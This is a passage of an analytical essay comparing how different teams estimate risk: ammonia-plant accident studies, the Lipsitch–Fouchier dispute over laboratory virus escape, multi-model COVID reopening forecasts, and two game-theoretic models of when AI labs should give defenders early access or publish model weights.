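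The six teams agreed better on which accidents were more likely. Four of them initially ranked failure of the ship-unloading arm as the most likely, and all six did when they recalculated with common assumptions. They had also largely agreed that the rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely, but one team's estimate for it rose more than 600-fold in the recalculation, and only four teams still ranked it last. The seventh team, which counted failures without considering how likely each one was, ranked the ship-unloading arm among the least likely accidents and the truck's tank among the most likely. The agreement among the other six was therefore partly due to their shared method.

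The disagreement mattered for some decisions but not others. Some planning rules restrict building within the distance at which a leak would kill 1% of the people exposed. For a ruptured pressurized tank, one team put this distance at 570 meters and another at 3,800, which makes the larger restricted area 44 times the smaller. The teams also estimated how many people could die in an accident expected once in 100,000 years. Their answers ranged from 20 to 2,000, but the Dutch limit was 10, so every team that made this calculation found the plant unacceptable. The coordinators had invented a dense population nearby, so the result doesn't show whether the real plant was acceptable.

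### A dispute over laboratory viruses

In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and certain other viruses more transmissible or more dangerous in mammals. Supporters hoped the research would help health authorities recognize dangerous strains in nature, and critics feared a modified virus would escape. Two published estimates of that risk differ so much that a reader might doubt they describe the same thing.

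Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They estimated the risk of a pandemic by multiplying two probabilities. The first was the chance of an accidental infection, about 0.2% a year for each laboratory, based on four infections reported in 2,044 laboratory-years of high-containment work with dangerous pathogens in the United States. The second was the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak, which was between 5% and 60%. This gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did such work.

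Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied with a calculation for his own ten-person laboratory in Rotterdam. Using the same accident reports, he estimated that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years. The table shows where the difference comes from, using the high end of each estimate.

| Step in Fouchier's calculation | Risk divided by |
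|---|---|
| Count infections per worker instead of per laboratory | 3.4 |
| Count only infections with viruses | 4 |
| Allow for airtight cabinets, training and other precautions | 10 |
| Vaccinate workers | 2.9 |
| Give antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Assume vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine exposed workers | 100 |
| Assume the virus spreads less well than a pandemic strain | 2 |
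| **All steps together** | **39 million** |

The choice of which data to count, covered in the first two rows, accounts for a factor of only 14. The adjustments for precautions and for the virus itself, covered in the other six, account for a factor of almost three million. Most of the gap comes from steps that the 2014 calculation did not contain, so varying its infection rate would never have revealed a gap this large.

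Fouchier had a good reason to add steps, because an average over many laboratories is a poor guide to one with unusually strict precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby had themselves listed vaccination and better containment as reasons their estimate might be too high. But the sizes of Fouchier's reductions are much harder to defend. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, call his factor of 10 for precautions arbitrary. They estimate that vaccines and drugs together reduce an infected worker's contagiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, not the 100 Fouchier used. They also argue that he counts some protection twice, because many workers in the accident reports had already received vaccines and prompt treatment.

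The data were also open to dispute. When nobody has observed an event in n years, a standard rule puts the highest plausible yearly rate at about 3/n. Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are thus compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%, not far below the original 0.2%. Fouchier also calculated the rate per worker by counting everyone with permission to enter, however little time they spent inside. Records from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which counted hours of work, showed about one infection per 100 full-time years, a rate 700 times higher than Fouchier's ceiling of one per 70,000.

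A more basic problem is that Fouchier multiplied the safeguards' effects together as if they were independent. Drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If they always start in time, they cut the risk by a factor of 5 × 100 = 500. But if one infection in ten goes unnoticed, at least a tenth of the risk remains, so together they cut it less than tenfold. This is the common cause problem that the ten teams studied at Grohnde. Lipsitch and Inglesby mention three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which material left a high-containment laboratory because staff wrongly thought it was harmless. In such a case, the first laboratory's precautions don't protect people in the second.

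Framing also explains some of the disagreement. Fouchier considered one well-run laboratory and compared its risk with that of natural influenza pandemics, which had occurred about every 30 years. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a whole field of research and wanted to compare it with other ways of spending the same money on influenza. The number of laboratories makes a large difference. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites a count of 14 laboratories doing similar work in 2017. If each had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic, their combined chance over ten years would be about 1% to 13%.

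*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) describes an independent assessment that the US National Institutes of Health commissioned from the firm Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the firm put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%. Even if a hundred laboratories shared the lowest figure equally, the risk from each would still be thousands of times higher than Fouchier's estimate. The paper then doubled the range to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries, which raised it to between 0.016% and 0.8%. Both adjustments widened the scope of the estimate without changing how often laboratory workers were assumed to have accidents.

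### Sixteen groups and one reopening decision

The epidemic modelers in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) agreed much more about what to do. In mid-2020, 16 groups used 17 models to analyze when a typical American county of 100,000 people should reopen nonessential workplaces during the COVID-19 pandemic. The county could reopen at once, two weeks after cases peaked, or when cases fell to 5% of the peak, or it could stay closed for the full six months. Each group gave a probability distribution for every option's effect on infections, deaths, peak hospital admissions, the chance of a new outbreak, and days of closure.

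The groups worked in two rounds with a discussion in between. At first they disagreed even about how many days workplaces would be closed if they stayed closed for the full period. Some counted from the start of the forecast, and others from the first stay-at-home order or the declaration of an emergency. Once the organizers defined the term, the groups gave the same answer. It also became clear in the discussion that one option was badly designed. It called for reopening when cases fell to 1% of the peak, which never happened in several models, so the organizers raised the threshold to 5%.

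The pooled results of the second round are below. The infection figures for the two middle options are calculated from the percentage reductions that Shea and colleagues report.

| Option | Median infections | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 8,500 | 184 |
| Reopen at 5% of peak | 16,400 | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after peak | 26,000 | 96 |
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | 0 |

Immediate reopening was the worst option for infections in every model, although the projected numbers of cases were very different. The rankings of the other options were also generally consistent, though less so for the chance of a new outbreak. Shea and colleagues had not expected this agreement, given how little anyone then knew about the effect of closures. In hindsight it is perhaps less surprising. Reopening earlier means more contact between people, and in nearly any model of an infectious disease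 more contact means more infections, so the models could differ in almost everything else and still give this order.

Shea and colleagues also compared the results with data from 84 counties of similar size that had kept stay-at-home orders. The median county reported 48 deaths, and the pooled median forecast was 73. The forecast was fairly good for one made so early, but the comparison tests only one of the four options. Nobody could observe what would have happened in the same counties if they had reopened in May.

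### Why the ranking is not enough

The four options ranked in the opposite order on days of closure, so an official still had to weigh infections against closed workplaces, which requires knowing the size of the differences as well as the ranking. Moving from the 5% rule to full closure prevents about 7,800 infections but requires 55 more days of closure, or roughly 140 infections prevented per extra day. A county willing to close for a day to prevent 100 infections would therefore stay closed. But if all the infection estimates were half as large, the extra closure would prevent only about 70 per day, and the same county would do better to reopen at 5%. Two modelers could therefore agree on how the options rank for infections and still give this county different advice.

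The same thing can happen with release decisions. Suppose one team accepts the expected harms in the first invented release example (10, 20 and 50 units), a second thinks they should be three times as large, and a third thinks ten times. All three rank the options' harms in the same order. The table shows each option's expected value, with the benefits unchanged.

| Estimate of harm | No release | Controlled access | Open weights | Best option |
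|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −10 | 40 | 50 | Open weights |
| Three times as large | −30 | 0 | −50 | Controlled access |
| Ten times as large | −100 | −140 | −400 | No release |

Each team recommends a different option, although their estimates are much closer together than most of the ammonia plant estimates. Agreement on a ranking settles the decision only if the ranking includes everything the decision-maker cares about, or if one option is best on every measure. Shea and colleagues hoped that the 5% rule would be almost as good for health as full closure, with fewer days closed, but no option in the models did both.

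### Pooling the results

Shea and colleagues combined the groups' answers by averaging their probability distributions with equal weights, a method called a linear opinion pool:

F(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ Fᵢ(x)

Here Fᵢ(x) is group i's probability that the outcome will be x or less, and n is the number of groups. Pooling this way counts disagreement between groups as part of the uncertainty. Individual models tended to capture less than half of the pooled uncertainty, much as the teams in the early Ispra exercise gave error ranges that were too narrow. The wider range can be useful when comparing options. Staying closed and reopening two weeks after the peak had similar median peaks in hospital admissions, but in the pool, the later reopening had an 11% chance of exceeding the county's 200 beds and the earlier one had a 34% chance.

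Pooling can also make a central estimate more accurate, provided that the teams make different mistakes. If each team's error has a standard deviation of s and the errors of any two teams have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average has a standard deviation of:

s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 16 teams model the same risk and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates cuts the typical error to a quarter of a single team's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 73%, which is slightly worse than averaging two independent teams. Adding more teams with equally correlated errors would hardly help.

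Professional teams are often prone to the same mistakes. After the recalculation at the ammonia plant, three of the six teams gave exactly the same frequency for a major leak from the feed pipe. All three had used a failure rate of about one in ten million per meter per year. If that rate is wrong for this pipe, all three estimates are wrong, and counting them as three pieces of evidence would give far too much confidence in the result.

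Pooling also works badly when teams disagree about structure. The high ends of the two virus estimates are about 0.12% a year from Lipsitch and Inglesby and three in 100 billion from Fouchier. Their ordinary average is about one in 1,700 a year, half the larger figure. Averaging their logarithms, a common choice for quantities that span many orders of magnitude, gives about one in five million. The two results differ about 3,000-fold, and neither method helps to decide whether quarantine works when nobody notices an infection.

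In the reopening study, shared assumptions also limited what the groups' agreement could show. The organizers told every group to assume that schools stayed closed, travel restrictions continued and nobody traced the contacts of infected people. Every option except staying closed was a one-time reopening. The groups' agreement is good evidence for the ranking of those four options under those conditions, but it cannot show that closing workplaces was better than contact tracing, which was not one of the options. Shea and colleagues concluded that one-time reopening rules could not control the epidemic by themselves, and their partners at the CDC took the results as evidence for combining selective closures with other measures.

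The organizers cleared up a misunderstanding when they defined "days closed", but ruling out contact tracing was a shared assumption rather than a definition. It made the results easier to compare but removed a possible disagreement about what the county should do. Organizers of a similar comparison for AI release could ask each team to choose its own options and actors in the first round, then give every team the same set in the second. The difference between the rounds would show how much of the disagreement came from the framing.

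## A release model that favors giving defenders early access

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a release model in which a lab decides how long only defenders may use its new AI model. A defender and an adversary then race to patch or exploit software flaws. Giving defenders early access was the best choice in most of the versions they tested. Because the paper states the release model's rules in full, readers can look for the effects of framing within it, as they must when only one team has modeled a decision.

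### From secret flaws to secret models

The software industry already gives defenders a head start. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor first and publishes the details later, typically after 90 days. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) analyzes the choice of that deadline. In its model, a coordinator acting in the public interest decides how long to keep the flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. The best policy gives the vendor some time, but not unlimited time, before the flaw is disclosed.

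An invented example shows why. A vendor could finish a patch in 8 weeks if it hurried, but would take 20 if nobody pressed it. While the flaw is secret, attackers who find it by themselves do 1 unit of damage a week, but once it is public and still unpatched, attackers do 10. Publishing at once leads to 80 units of damage, setting no deadline leads to 20, and setting a deadline of 8 weeks leads to 8.

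Secrecy about a flaw protects people only if attackers are unlikely to find it themselves. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models disclosure as a game, in which disclosing can be the best policy only when the attacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. Landolt and colleagues start from this result and argue that AI is driving that effort toward zero, so attackers will find the flaws whether or not anyone discloses them. A lab can still withhold the AI model that finds them.

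### The rules of the race

Each of the game's 48 rounds lasts a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually over nine weeks, a figure based on industry data. The adversary has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. A week of attacks on a flaw does 1 unit of damage if no users have installed the patch, and less as more users install it.

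Once a patch ships, the adversary can also discover the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software. The invented release table could not represent this effect, but it can matter a great deal in this model. This route's share of the adversary's activity peaked at 21% with one flaw and 54% with two, and it disappeared if users installed patches about four times as fast.

Each side takes one action per round on one flaw. The action succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on the AI model in use, and after a failure that side can try again. If the probability is κ, success takes 1/κ rounds on average. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, Landolt and colleagues use 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for building an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. Shipping always takes one round.

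- Adversary: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds to a working exploit
- Defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 rounds to a shipped patch

With equal access, the adversary is therefore about three weeks ahead on average. If it has to use the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, its rates fall to 22% and 14%, and it needs about 11.7 rounds. The defender, still using Mythos Preview, then tends to finish first.

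### Solving the game backward

Landolt and colleagues solve the race by working backward from the last round. If we ignore patches for now, an adversary that has found a flaw but has no exploit yet can do no damage with one round left, because building the exploit would use up that round. With two rounds left, it has a 26% chance of being able to attack in the last one, so the expected damage is 0.26. With three left, it either builds the exploit in the first round and attacks twice, or fails and has two rounds left, as in the previous case. The expected damage is 0.26 × 2 + 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.71.

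The full game works in the same way, except that both sides move at once and a position includes everyone's progress on every flaw. For each position θ, the computer looks for the defender's best mix of moves, x, assuming that the adversary picks the most damaging reply, a:

V(θ) = maxₓ minₐ E[V(θ′) − damage this round]

Here θ′ is the position in the next round. Working back to the first round gives the defender's expected result for one release policy. The lab then compares the policies, which are public release, an embargo that keeps the model from both sides, and defender-first windows of 1 to 48 rounds. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, meaning that one player commits first and the others respond. The lab's payoff is:

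U = defender's welfare − 0.05 × rounds of delay

The defender's welfare is the expected damage, counted as a loss, minus a charge of 0.05 for each action the defender takes.

### A longer window for a second flaw

When there are two flaws, the best policy for Mythos Preview is to give defenders early access for 24 rounds, or 168 days. That is nearly twice the usual 90 days for disclosing a flaw. Compared with public release, this policy lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units.

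With a single flaw, the best window is 12 rounds. The defender can take one action a week, so a second flaw roughly doubles its work. Landolt and colleagues never used more than three flaws, because the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of flaws. By comparison, Mozilla, one of the partners that received early access to Mythos Preview from Anthropic, fixed 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release. The 24-week figure depends heavily on a limit that the modelers set to keep the calculation manageable, and they say that the game identifies a strategy rather than a precise duration.

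They also ran the game with both sides using the same model, repeating this for five successive models. Attack frequency rose from 0.27 with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, while the defender's welfare barely improved, from −13.79 to −13.22. They call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place, and attribute it to the defender's longer sequence of steps. The average times implied by their rates suggest a different emphasis.

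| Model shared by both sides | Rounds to a working exploit | Rounds to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

With the two oldest models, the defender finishes first despite its extra steps. If every rate had improved by the same factor, both sequences would have shortened almost equally, since only shipping and installation take a fixed time, though installation does hold the defender back. But the rate for building exploits rose 6.5-fold, while the rates for writing and testing patches rose about threefold. This difference, which comes from estimates by a panel of language models, accounts for most of the adversary's lead.

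### Why early access almost has to win

Landolt and colleagues tested the result by drawing 150 random sets of rates for each of four releases, based on the spread of the panel's estimates. They solved the one-flaw version of the game for each set.

| New model (previous model) | Early access is best | Median best window, in rounds | Attacks averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 | 41% |
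| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 | 23% |

Much of the result follows from the rules, so the percentages are weaker support than they look. A player may always do nothing. As long as the new model is at least as good as the old one at every step, an adversary with the new model could perform exactly like one with the old model by sitting out some of its turns, so receiving the new model later can never help the adversary. A longer window can therefore only reduce the damage or leave it unchanged. If delay had no downside, the longest window would be at least as good as any other.

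An embargo does even worse. It carries the same penalty for the lab as an early-access window that lasts the whole game, but the window gives the defender the better model. An embargo therefore cannot be the best option, except in marginal cases that depend on the small penalty for the defender's actions. The choice is effectively between early access and public release, and it depends on whether the reduction in damage is worth the delay.

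Drawing different rates changes the size of that reduction, but cannot turn it into an increase unless the "new" model comes out worse than the old one. This happens often because Landolt and colleagues drew the two models' rates independently, and the panel rated Opus 4.6 only slightly above Opus 4.5. The game assumes that the newer model is at least as good on all five rates, but with the reported spreads this is true in only about one draw in eight. Many of the draws that early access lost probably broke this assumption. If so, the 80% understates how consistently the game favors early access when the assumption holds. Even 100% would have been weak evidence about real releases, because no draw changed the actors, the options or the penalty for delay.

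### The price of delay

Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what a week's delay costs a lab, so they first ran the game with invented rates and a range of delay costs. The best window was intermediate in length only within a certain band of costs, and they chose 0.05 from that band. Their finding that the best window is neither zero nor the whole game therefore depends partly on the cost they chose. But they also show how the window for Mythos Preview shrinks as the cost of delay rises, and early access still did better than public release throughout the range they examined.

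The 24-week window loses 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units to delay and gains 3.48. Public release would beat this window if each week of delay lost more than 0.145 units, about three times the chosen 0.05, although a shorter window might then beat both. If a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw does $100 million of damage, the model assumes the lab loses $5 million for each week of delay, and public release would beat the 24-week window if that loss exceeded $14.5 million.

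Everyone who is not a defender, including scientists, businesses and ordinary users, waits as long as the adversary does, and the game has no separate term for what they lose. An analyst could raise the weekly delay cost to include those losses, but the value of 0.05 is not based on any estimate of them.

The lab in the game also counts all of the defender's losses as its own. If it counted less than about a third of them, it would prefer public release to the 24-week window. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a real lab may choose a shorter window than is best for society, and propose work on incentives to close the gap.

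Delay could also do harm by slowing down patching. In the model by Arora and colleagues, the vendor adjusts its pace to the deadline, so too much time is harmful. *The Oracle's Gambit* leaves this effect out. Its defender aims only to limit the damage, however long the window is. If real companies responded to six months of protection by patching in the fifth month, a long window would be worth less than the game suggests.

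### How the researchers defend their simplifications

The adversary in the game cares only about doing damage and loses nothing by attacking. Landolt and colleagues defend this as an upper bound on harm, since a real attacker with something to lose would attack less. The assumption is cautious for estimating damage, but not for choosing how long defenders get early access. If the game overstates the damage under public release, it probably also overstates how much damage a head start prevents, while the losses from delay stay the same.

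The defender can see everything the adversary has done so far and can use this to choose which flaw to work on. Landolt and colleagues concede that this makes the defender too strong, but argue that it does not affect the release decision because the protection comes from the difference in AI models, not from the defender's view of its opponent. That seems plausible, although they did not solve a version in which the defender sees only some of the adversary's actions. Such a defender would do worse under every policy, and nobody can tell from this game whether it would gain more or less from a head start.

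Landolt and colleagues justify the limit of 48 rounds as isolating a single release. Within that period, the adversary can get the new capability only when the lab publishes it. It cannot steal the model, obtain it from a careless partner or use a rival's product. Any of these would end the defender's advantage early while the delay continued to hurt the lab. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), another release model, accounts for rival products. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work, along with safeguards on the released model. For now, the lab in their model cannot offer the public controlled access, which is how companies release most of their strongest models.

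In the game, patches that pass testing always work. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) found that AI-written repairs can pass the first checks and still fail against a later attack. Such failures would slow the defender, and a panel that relies on benchmark scores for patching could easily miss them. That error would matter because, when Landolt and colleagues varied the rates in the game, those for writing and testing patches had the largest effect on both attack success and the defender's welfare.

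### Five experts, one language model

Nobody has measured how often a defender using Mythos Preview finishes testing a patch in a given week, so Landolt and colleagues estimated their rates with a method that two of them, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, had developed. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then revise. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the experts with language models assigned different roles. Landolt and colleagues assigned the roles of defensive specialist, malware analyst, AI security researcher, threat-intelligence analyst and compliance officer. All five ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so that none of the models under assessment would rate itself.

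The method has produced accurate estimates when checked against known results. Lorenz and Fritz hid one score at a time from tables of AI systems' results on three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked panels to estimate it from the rest. For the two strongest models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of about five percentage points. The estimates lost most of their accuracy when the names of the systems and benchmarks were removed, so the panels were using knowledge about the systems as well as patterns in the numbers.

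They also used a GPT-5.1 panel to repeat a study in which two groups of human experts judged how much AI help would raise the chance of successfully developing malware. The panel's answers differed from the first human group's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6, so a human panel would not necessarily have given Landolt and colleagues better numbers.

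Still, estimating the release game's inputs is harder than filling a gap in a table of scores. The panel had to convert success rates on whole benchmark tasks into the chance of completing one step in one round. Suppose its estimates are closer to the chance of success per attempt, and each side can make ten independent attempts a week. The adversary's weekly chance of building an exploit then rises from 26% to 95% with Mythos Preview, and from 14% to 78% with Opus 4.6. Holding the adversary to the older model would delay its first exploit by about two days on average, instead of 4.6 weeks. The size of the head start therefore depends on the link between rounds and calendar time, which Landolt and colleagues describe as approximate.

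The panel's spread is a poor indicator of such errors. In another replication, Lorenz and Fritz compared the effect of changing the role with the effect of changing the underlying language model. They were replicating a ransomware study by Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

| Average difference between estimates | First round | After discussion |
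|---|---|---|
| Different roles, same language model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same role, different language models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Discussion removed most of the disagreement between roles but hardly any between models. Some answers differed far more than these averages suggest. For example, the GPT-5.1 panel settled on a median of 27 for the number of criminal groups that would be active if they had the most capable AI assistance, while the Opus 4.1 panel settled on 175. The human experts' median was 30.

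Members of a panel can also agree on a mistake. One question in the ransomware study asked for the average ransom but didn't specify whether to include victims who paid nothing. The human experts left those victims out, as intended, but four of the five roles in each AI panel included them. In the Opus 4.1 panel, the one role that had read the question as intended then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because the estimate was an outlier. Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, which would have been much harder with human experts.

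Lorenz and Fritz themselves advise against using the final spread as a measure of uncertainty, and recommend looking at the first round and at disagreement between language models. The random draws in *The Oracle's Gambit* instead used the spread among five roles run on one model. For Mythos Preview that spread was 6 to 8 percentage points, so the panel had not converged on one answer, but the spread does not capture errors that all five roles shared. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) found similar reasons for caution about simulated experts in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*. They compared older language models with six security professionals and found that the models' answers varied too little and clustered near the middle. They recommend using such panels to try out a survey, not to replace the experts.

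Combining forecasts from different language models should help, though perhaps not much. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to combine five forecasts on 113 questions about world events. The best combination used four different models, and the model that was hardest to replace ranked third in accuracy but made unusual errors. But Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, which are now several generations old. Averaging three such models would reduce the typical error by only about 8%, according to the formula for pooling several teams' estimates.

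Disagreement between models would have been useful even without averaging. Lorenz and Fritz's replication of the ransomware study cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. For a similar sum, a second panel using another company's model could have re-estimated the rates for Mythos Preview. If its estimates had shown patching improving as much as exploitation, the defender would have kept its early lead under equal access, and the case for a 24-week window would have looked weaker.

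## A release model in which every policy can win

*The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that the adversary can get the new capability only from the lab, so withholding the model always delays the adversary. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* drops that assumption. Adversaries and defenders may both find a substitute while the lab withholds its model, and if adversaries find one sooner, withholding gives them a head start. Commey's decision model covers four policies, each of which is best for some set of inputs.

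### Four policies and three groups

The lab has already trained its AI model. It can offer controlled access, or grant a defender-first window and publish the weights with safeguards when the window ends. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions. A skilled user can remove the safeguards, but many casual users will not.

Three groups respond to this choice. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies or organized criminal groups, might get a substitute by stealing weights, training a copy on a hosted model's answers, buying access through a middleman or downloading a foreign model. Distributed defenders, such as small utilities and the volunteers who maintain free software, have fewer of these options. Opportunistic attackers do harm only if a capable model is easy to get and use.

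Commey scores each policy r by its welfare:

W(r) = b_r/ρ − J_r − I_r

Here b_r is the yearly benefit from ordinary use. Dividing it by the discount rate ρ gives the present value of a benefit that continues forever. J_r is the present value of all the harm people do with the capability, and I_r is a one-time deduction for losses that nobody can undo once the weights are in circulation. Under a defender-first window, these terms switch to their open-release values when the window ends, and the model subtracts a separate amount for each year of delay.

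Each year's harm has two parts. One is opportunistic misuse, a fixed yearly amount for each policy. The other depends on the gap between the adversaries' capability and the defenders':

h(gap) = log(1 + e^(γ·gap)) / γ

This harm is close to zero when defenders are far ahead, and it rises by almost one unit for each further unit of gap when adversaries are far ahead. γ sets how sharply the curve bends between these extremes. Defenders get extra credit for reaching more of the ecosystem, because a volunteer who fixes widely used software protects everyone who runs it.

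### Whom a restriction delays

The time a group takes to find a substitute follows an exponential distribution, so a group still without one has the same chance of finding one each day. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). In the baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and defenders 0.70, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. These rates, like all the inputs, are illustrative assumptions.

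If having the capability from today onward counts as 1, having it only once a substitute arrives counts as λ/(λ + ρ) on average, because later access is discounted. At the baseline discount rate of 35% a year, this is 0.73 for adversaries and 0.67 for defenders. The fraction rises with λ, so a restriction leaves adversaries with more access than defenders whenever adversaries find substitutes faster.

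Publishing the weights most helps groups that would otherwise still be waiting for a substitute. After t years, release adds q·e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability, where q is how useful the model is to the group and λ is the rate at which the group would otherwise get a substitute. Commey gives an example that counts against openness. If the rate is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, and the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), release adds 0.82 to the adversaries' capability after one year but only 0.22 to the defenders', because most defenders would have had a substitute by then.

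Comparing speeds alone can also mislead when the model is more useful to one side. With rates of 2 for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders, withholding appears to hurt mainly defenders. But if the model is five times as useful for attack as for defense, release adds slightly more to the adversaries' capability (0.68) than to the defenders' (0.61).

### When open release overtakes control

Commey uses a simpler version of the model, in which harm rises linearly with capability, to find the point where open release becomes the better policy. If adversaries find a substitute for the released model sooner, controlled access does worse because their harm begins sooner. The speed of substitution doesn't affect open release, which gives adversaries the model from the first day.

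In an invented example, adversaries with the capability do 1 unit of harm a year and the discount rate is 20%, so harm that starts today and never stops has a present value of 5. Suppose open release would be 3 units worse than control if adversaries never found a substitute. As their rate λ rises, control loses up to 5 units of its advantage:

open release minus control = −3 + 5 · λ/(λ + 0.2)

This reaches zero at a rate of 0.3, or an average wait of 3.3 years. If adversaries would find a substitute sooner than that, open release is better. If open release started 4 units behind, the wait would have to be shorter than 1.25 years. If it started 6 units behind, no rate would be fast enough, because control can lose at most 5. Severe opportunistic misuse or large irreversible losses can put open release this far behind. But if the benefits of open release put it ahead from the start, it wins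 at every rate.

In the limiting case, an adversary already has an adequate substitute, so withholding takes nothing away from it. The decision still depends on how release affects everyone else. Suppose release would produce 0.5 units a year in wider benefits and better defense, but 0.3 units a year of harm from new opportunistic misuse. At a 20% discount rate, the net gain of 0.2 units a year has a present value of 1, so release is worthwhile only if the irreversible losses are less than 1.

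The full model, with its curved harm function, behaves similarly. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, safeguarded open weights overtake controlled access once adversaries' average wait for a substitute falls below about three years. Minimally restricted weights never overtake controlled access, scoring −1.955 against its −1.951 even if adversaries have a substitute on the first day.

### When defenders finish in time

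A defender-first window protects people only if the selected defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. Let μ be the rate at which they deploy it and τ the length of the window. Two chances then have to be multiplied. The chance that deployment comes before substitution is μ/(μ + λ), since the faster process tends to finish first. The chance that at least one of them has happened by the end of the window is 1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ). With exponential waiting times the two are independent, so:

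chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey works through a case in which defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4, and the window lasts a year. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 0.989, so defenders succeed only 11.0% of the time. A longer window hardly helps, because even an unlimited one would raise their chance only to 11.1%. Doubling the deployment rate would raise it to 20%. A lab in this position would do better to pay for patching than to lengthen the window.

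The baseline is much more favorable, with a deployment rate of 2.5. Its best window, 1.72 years, gives defenders a 72% chance. This figure depends on the exponential assumption as well as the rates. If the substitute arrived exactly at its average date of 1.05 years, the chance would be 93%, because adversaries could no longer get it in the first few months. A rival's product may well be closer to this fixed-date case, since a company that has just begun training a comparable model is unlikely to release it within a week.

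### The baseline result, taken apart

With the baseline inputs, the defender-first window scores best, at −1.067. Publishing at once with safeguards is close behind at −1.112, followed by controlled access at −1.459 and publishing with minimal restrictions at −1.955. All four scores are negative because harm outweighs benefits under every policy, so only the differences matter. Commey warns against treating the 1.72-year figure as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum the model allows.

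One can reproduce the four scores from the published inputs and split them into parts.

| | Defender-first window | Safeguarded open weights | Controlled access | Minimally restricted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 1.14 |
| Harm from sophisticated adversaries | −1.04 | −1.03 | −1.62 | −0.81 |
| Opportunistic misuse | −0.40 | −0.67 | −0.07 | −1.77 |
| Irreversible losses | −0.21 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.52 |
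| Cost of delay | −0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Welfare | −1.07 | −1.11 | −1.46 | −1.96 |

The window comes out best because it postpones opportunistic misuse, which saves 0.27, and irreversible losses, which saves 0.17. Together these savings slightly exceed the lost benefits and the penalty for delay. The defenders' head start doesn't explain the result, since harm from sophisticated adversaries is about the same as if the lab published safeguarded weights immediately.

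Defenders gain so little from the window because the baseline inputs make open release good for defense. When everyone has the safeguarded model, defenders are more capable than adversaries, and the yearly harm from sophisticated adversaries is 0.36, compared with 0.46 when nobody has it. A reader who thinks that spreading the capability to both sides helps attackers more would reject this comparison and much of the case for either kind of early release.

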